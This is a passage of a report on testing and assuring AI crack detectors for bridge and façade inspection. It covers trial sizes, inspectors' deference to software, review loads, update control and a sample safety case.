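Finding 29 out of 29 cracks in a trial supports a claim of at least 90 per cent detection with 95 per cent confidence, because a detector with a lower rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of finding them all. To support a claim of any other minimum rate p at the same confidence, a trial with no misses needs ln(0.05) / ln(p) cracks, rounded up. A trial that allows misses needs more cracks, as the table shows.

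| Detection rate to prove, with 95% confidence | Cracks needed if it misses none | If it misses one | If it misses two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Proving a 99 per cent detection rate takes about ten times as many cracks as proving a 90 per cent rate. The main task in the Purdue trial had 70 cracks, so even an inspector who found them all could not have proved a 99 per cent rate.

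Small trials also fail many good detectors. One that finds 95 per cent of cracks has only a 23 per cent chance of finding all 29 in a 29-crack trial. With 61 cracks and two misses allowed, its chance of passing rises to 41 per cent. A maker whose detector fails may try again, and a detector with a true rate of exactly 90 per cent has a 38 per cent chance of passing the 29-crack trial at least once in ten attempts. The assessor should therefore see every attempt and set the pass rule before the first one. ENIQ already asks for a plan, written in advance, for how the assessors will evaluate the results.

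The arithmetic assumes that each crack is a separate test. Twenty-nine photographs of one crack count as one test, and ten cracks on one girder may not be fully separate tests because they may share the same paint and lighting. The cracks should also be at or near the smallest size the detector is meant to find, because success on long cracks proves little about short ones. The trial also needs plenty of sound steel or concrete, and ENIQ asks that blind trials include enough blank zones as well as defective ones.

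A tool must be tested on structures that its developers did not use to build it. Paterson and colleagues call for people independent of the developers to collect and manage separate verification data, with extra examples of difficult but realistic cases. ENIQ adds that a defect a person would spot easily can be difficult for software because the training data contained few examples of it. For a façade detector, this could be a crack in an unusual colour of tile.

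Paterson and colleagues also ask developers to justify the link between a safety requirement and the score they use to test it. In their example, the car must detect a stop sign in 95 per cent of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres. They translate this and two related requirements into a mean average precision of at least 0.90, but the developers must show that a program with that score meets the original requirements. The maker of a crack detector would have to do the same before offering an F1 score as evidence of safety.

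For many components, it is too expensive to produce enough test defects for a statistical proof. ENIQ therefore uses the technical justification to argue that results on a few test pieces also apply to other defects. According to Gandossi and Simola's *A Bayesian Framework for the Quantitative Modelling of the ENIQ Methodology* (2007), the outcome is generally a statement about whether there is high confidence in the inspection. An engineer can't use such a statement directly in a reliability calculation, which needs a probability of detection. Lindgren takes a stricter position in *Validated and Deployable AI/ML for NDT Data Diagnostics*, based on work at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, where engineering decisions require statistical bounds on performance.

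Standards for measuring detection already exist, and Kompanets and colleagues name the American military handbook MIL-HDBK-1823A as the most prominent. But Samsami finds that suppliers of AI for construction publish no failure rates. Requiring them to publish a detection curve, the false-call rate and the test conditions would be new.

### Testing inspectors and software together

A detector can perform well when tested alone and still make an inspection worse if inspectors stop looking where it has marked nothing. To measure this, an assessor could have two groups of working inspectors examine the same photographs. One group would see the software's marks on the first half, and the other would see them on the second half.

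The organisers would also plant errors. They would delete the marks from some cracks, move other marks onto sound material nearby, and label some serious defects as harmless. The inspectors would know that the software makes mistakes but not which ones the organisers had added.

The most important result is how many of the unmarked cracks people find. The share of cases in which they defer when the software has marked nothing, called d in the earlier calculation, is:

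d = 1 − (share found when the software leaves the crack unmarked) / (share found without software)

If inspectors find 62 per cent of these cracks without software but only 31 per cent when the software is running and leaves them unmarked, then d is 50 per cent. A joint trial would therefore replace the assumed values of d with a measured one.

Detecting a smaller effect takes a fairly large trial. If deference reduced the detection rate from 62 to 50 per cent, researchers would need about 270 attempts with the software and 270 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Thirty inspectors could provide these if each examined nine unmarked cracks with the software and nine others without it. This calculation assumes that every attempt is independent, so the number actually needed would depend on how much inspectors and cracks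 differ.

It is hard to test how often inspectors defer to the software when its errors are as rare as they are at work. If one photograph in 100 shows a crack and the software misses 19 per cent of those cracks, an inspector would have to study about 4,700 photographs to see nine that it missed. That would take 39 hours at 30 seconds each. A shorter trial with more frequent errors would probably make inspectors more suspicious of the software than they are at work, and so underestimate how often they defer to it.

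Firms could get more realistic results by adding a few photographs of known defects, with the software's marks removed, to ordinary jobs over several months. A coordinator would keep a list of the added photographs, tell the inspector the result afterwards and delete those photographs before anyone wrote the report.

Existing standards cover only part of what assurance would require. ENIQ says operators must take part in any qualification meant to cover human factors, under conditions as close as possible to real ones. The example process in its guide to machine learning includes a blind test for human analysts, but neither document calls for deliberate software errors. According to the guide, the operator's role will also shrink, which doesn't fit a bridge inspection where a person accepts or rejects each mark. AMLAS does not cover testing of the whole system. Testing people with planted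 errors is therefore still a proposal, although the experiments with virtual bridges and chocolate moulds show that researchers can do it.

The assessor would also need a pass rule. A reasonable one would require that inspectors with the software find more cracks in total than inspectors without it, and that their detection rate on cracks the software did not mark fall by no more than a limit the owner sets beforehand.

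### A review load that a named person can carry

Lloyd's Register's advisory *Guidance note for the use of machine learning and AI in NDE* leaves responsibility for inspection results with qualified people and their organisations. Those people need enough time to do the work. Samsami wants reviewers' capacity stated as a number and argues that nobody should call human oversight effective until someone has shown that it is. She notes that a widely used American framework for managing AI risk deliberately sets no level of acceptable risk, so each organisation must choose its own.

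The joint trial could supply the number. ENIQ wants the time allowed in a qualification trial to match the time available on site, where this is relevant. An owner could do the reverse and prohibit inspectors from working faster on site than they did when they passed. An inspector who passed at 20 seconds per photograph, in sessions totalling four hours a day, could review 720 photographs a day, so 6,000 would take just over eight days.

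The plan should name the reviewer and cover what happens when there are too many photographs to review on time, such as after an earthquake, when many owners want inspections in the same week. The firm could add a second reviewer or extend the deadline. If it can do neither, the report should list the surfaces nobody examined. An auditor could compare the plan with the software's log of how long each photograph was on screen, though the log can't show whether the reviewer was paying attention.

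When several programs are connected, someone must also check what passes between them. Samsami recommends naming a person responsible for each hand-off. For example, that person would confirm a bridge's condition score before the forecasting program used it to set the repair budget. No inspection standard described here sets a numerical limit on how much AI output one person may review, so such a limit is also a proposal.

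### Independent searches and design checks

To keep an inspector's search independent, the software can hide its marks until the inspector has saved a list of findings. Two medical studies described earlier found no clear benefit from having people judge first, but the saved list shows what the inspector and the software each found separately, so an engineer can estimate how many defects both missed. The joint trial should use the same procedure, because inspectors may search less carefully when they know the software will search after them.

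A full search by a person takes time, so the amount of independent checking should depend on how much harm a miss could do.

Engineers already apply this principle to design. A guidance annex in the first edition of the Eurocode on the basis of design gives three levels of checking. Designers check their own work when failure would have minor consequences, someone else in their organisation checks it for ordinary structures, and a separate organisation checks it when the consequences would be most serious. ENIQ similarly varies the amount of evidence and the independence of the assessors. An assessor may be an outside organisation, an independent part of the operator's organisation or a panel formed for a single qualification.

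The table below is a proposal for applying the same principle to AI.

| Harm that a miss could cause | Search without the software's marks | Check of a design that AI helped to produce |
|---|---|---|
| A larger repair bill | A random sample of the unmarked photographs | The designer compares it with a hand calculation |
| Injury to someone below | Every photograph of surfaces above places people use, and a sample of the rest | Another engineer in the firm works from the drawings |
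| Collapse of the structure | The whole of each critical member, at arm's length | A separate organisation builds its own structural model |

Where the law is stricter, as it is for façades in Singapore, the law applies.

Someone other than the inspector should choose a random sample of the unmarked photographs after the inspector has finished. The independent teams that reinspect a sample of American bridges could include areas that software left unmarked.

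A design checker can lose independence without noticing. If an AI enters a 6-metre span for an 8-metre beam and the checker loads the same file into another program, both programs will give the same wrong answer. The checker should take the dimensions from the drawings and shouldn't use the same language model to read them. The contract should also list the joints and construction stages to be checked, since the reviewer of the Miami footbridge didn't check them.

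There is less guidance on language models than on crack detectors. Paterson and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for programs that learn from labelled examples, not for generative AI, and ENIQ's guide focuses on the same kind of program. To test a language model that checks designs, an assessor could still plant errors in real designs and count how many a human checker finds after reading a report that everything passes.

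### Updates, overrides and misses

A trial provides evidence about only one version of the software. ENIQ requires developers to stop the program learning before qualification, so that it can't change during or after the trial. The standards body ASTM (2021) likewise limits its guide on assisted defect recognition to software whose code and parameters stay fixed after qualification. ENIQ suggests that a developer could let a second copy learn from new inspections, as long as nobody uses its results until that copy has also been qualified.

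ENIQ says that any technical change to qualified equipment or procedures must go back to the assessors. For a drone inspection, this would include a new camera or a new software version. Many detectors run on the maker's servers, so the contract would have to prevent the maker from updating them without notice.

After an update, the assessor should run the old and new versions on the same cracks and compare the results crack by crack. Suppose each version finds 180 of 200 cracks, but the new one misses 12 that the old one found. The detection rate hasn't changed, but inspectors who had learned where to distrust the old version would now be wrong about those 12. The assessor must keep the test photographs secret so that developers can't tune the software to them.

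Certificates with a fixed lifetime may not work well for AI. DNV normally issues certificates for three to five years, and warns that each new data point could invalidate an AI system's certificate. That is an exaggeration for a detector that has stopped learning, because new photographs don't change it. But the photographs may show surfaces that the detector handles badly, so DNV is right to recommend continuous monitoring and regular updates to the evidence.

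ENIQ recommends monitoring the false-call rate as an early warning. Most of what a detector examines is sound, so if it performs poorly on an unfamiliar surface, false calls should rise before anyone notices the missed defects. This won't always work. On the Polish bridge pier described earlier, the detector marked nothing at its usual threshold, so the false-call rate would have been zero while it missed every crack. Owners should therefore investigate an unusually low number of marks as well as an unusually high one.

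Each time an inspector rejects one of the software's marks or adds a defect it missed, the record should include the photograph, the software version, the inspector's reason and the result of any closer examination. If an inspector accepts every mark for months, the software may be very good, or the inspector may be deferring to it. Planting errors in the software's output and checking whether the inspector catches them can show which is happening.

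Reports of missed defects also need to reach other users. Under ENIQ's method, the assessors must update the evidence if experience on site differs from the trial results. A similar rule for crack detectors could require anyone who finds a missed defect to tell the maker, and the maker to warn every customer who inspects similar structures. The British scheme CROSS could publish these reports.

### A one-page safety case for a façade detector

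The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS) presents a safety case as a diagram in which claims branch into smaller claims until each is supported by evidence. It gives examples for wildfire detection, emergency braking and sepsis treatment, but none for a building or bridge. The table below sketches a safety case for a hypothetical façade detector, and all the results in it are invented.

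| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Engineers who use version 3.2 miss fewer of the listed defects than engineers who don't |
| Stated use | Cracks at least 1 mm wide and 100 mm long in painted render, photographed dry and in daylight from no more than 4 metres, at 0.5 mm per pixel or finer |
| Not for | Hollow render, hidden fixings, causes, severity, or deciding that a wall is sound |
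| Detection | The detector found 59 of 61 cracks close to the minimum size, each on a different building that its developers had not used |
| False calls | It marked 80 of 2,000 photographs of sound wall (4 per cent) |
| Joint trial | Thirty engineers found 61 per cent of the cracks without the detector. When they knew it would search after them, they found 58 per cent in their own search. They accepted 90 per cent of its correct marks |
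| Review load | 6,000 photographs at 20 seconds each take 33 hours, and the named engineer has 36 |
| Independence | The engineer saves a list of findings before seeing the marks |
| Changes | A new software version or camera needs a new detection trial |
| Reasons to stop | The detector marks more than 8 per cent or fewer than 1 per cent of the photographs, or someone finds a missed defect above a pavement |
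| Main assumption | The 61 test cracks are typical of those on the buildings where engineers will use the detector |

The claim holds even if the engineer and the detector miss the same cracks. The trial supports a detection rate of at least 90 per cent, and engineers accepted 90 per cent of the correct marks, so they should find about 81 per cent of the cracks from the marks alone. Even if their own search added nothing, they would miss about 19 per cent, compared with 39 per cent without the detector. If the misses were independent, they would miss only about 8 per cent (0.42 × 0.19), but an owner claiming that figure would also have to prove the independence.

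An assessor would probably start by asking how the organisers knew where the 61 cracks were. If the organisers relied on old inspection reports, the trial left out cracks that people tend to overlook. A close examination from scaffolding before the trial would be better evidence. The assessor would also check whether the painted render on the test buildings matched that on the owner's buildings in texture and colour.

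Several parties would have to supply the evidence. Hafver (2025), presenting DNV's approach, lists divided responsibility as a difficulty in assuring AI and suggests modularity as the solution. Here, the maker could answer for the detection trial, the drone firm for distance and image quality, and the engineering firm for review time. The engineer would still need to see all three parts, because a good detection result is no use if the drone flew too far from the wall.

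### How much proof is worth waiting for

Assurance costs money and takes time, and inspectors working without software miss many cracks in the meantime. If the joint trial occupied 30 engineers for three days at $1,000 a day, their time would cost $90,000. That is $180 per inspection for a firm with 500 inspections, which most owners could afford, but $4,500 per inspection for a small firm with 20. It would make more sense for public agencies or trade bodies to maintain shared test structures and photographs, especially since ENIQ warns that realistic test pieces are expensive and slow to make.

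A high pass mark could also keep out software that would improve inspections. A regulator that required 90 per cent detection from software but tested no inspectors would demand more than the best Purdue inspector achieved, and would reject some detectors in favour of people who perform worse. Testing inspectors on known cracks, as Campbell and colleagues propose, would make the comparison fairer.

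There is still good reason to be stricter with software, because a detector with a blind spot can miss the same kind of crack on thousands of bridges, whereas an inspector's affects only the bridges that person visits. Owners who all use the same detector also lose the chance that the next inspector will notice what the last one missed.

If the earlier figures for 50-millimetre cracks hold, inspectors who wait to use the detector miss 197 more cracks in every 1,000 than inspectors who defer to it fully. But if the drone's images have only half a pixel per millimetre, inspectors who defer fully miss about 291 more in every 1,000 than inspectors working alone.

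Even a small trial could distinguish these two cases. With 29 cracks, the detector would find about 24 on average in the first case and nine in the second. Neither result would prove 90 per cent detection, but the first would support using the detector to supplement a full human search, and the second would show that nobody should rely on it at that distance.

Owners could therefore introduce a detector in stages. After a small detection trial, inspectors would search everything themselves and then look at the detector's marks. This should add cracks to their findings without removing any, provided the joint test shows that their own search doesn't suffer. The saved lists and follow-up examinations would show what each search missed. An owner should let inspectors skip unmarked areas only after a larger trial, and only for defects on which the detector has passed. ENIQ's qualification levels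 similarly range from a short statement based on existing evidence to full-scale blind trials, depending on how much safety relies on the inspection.
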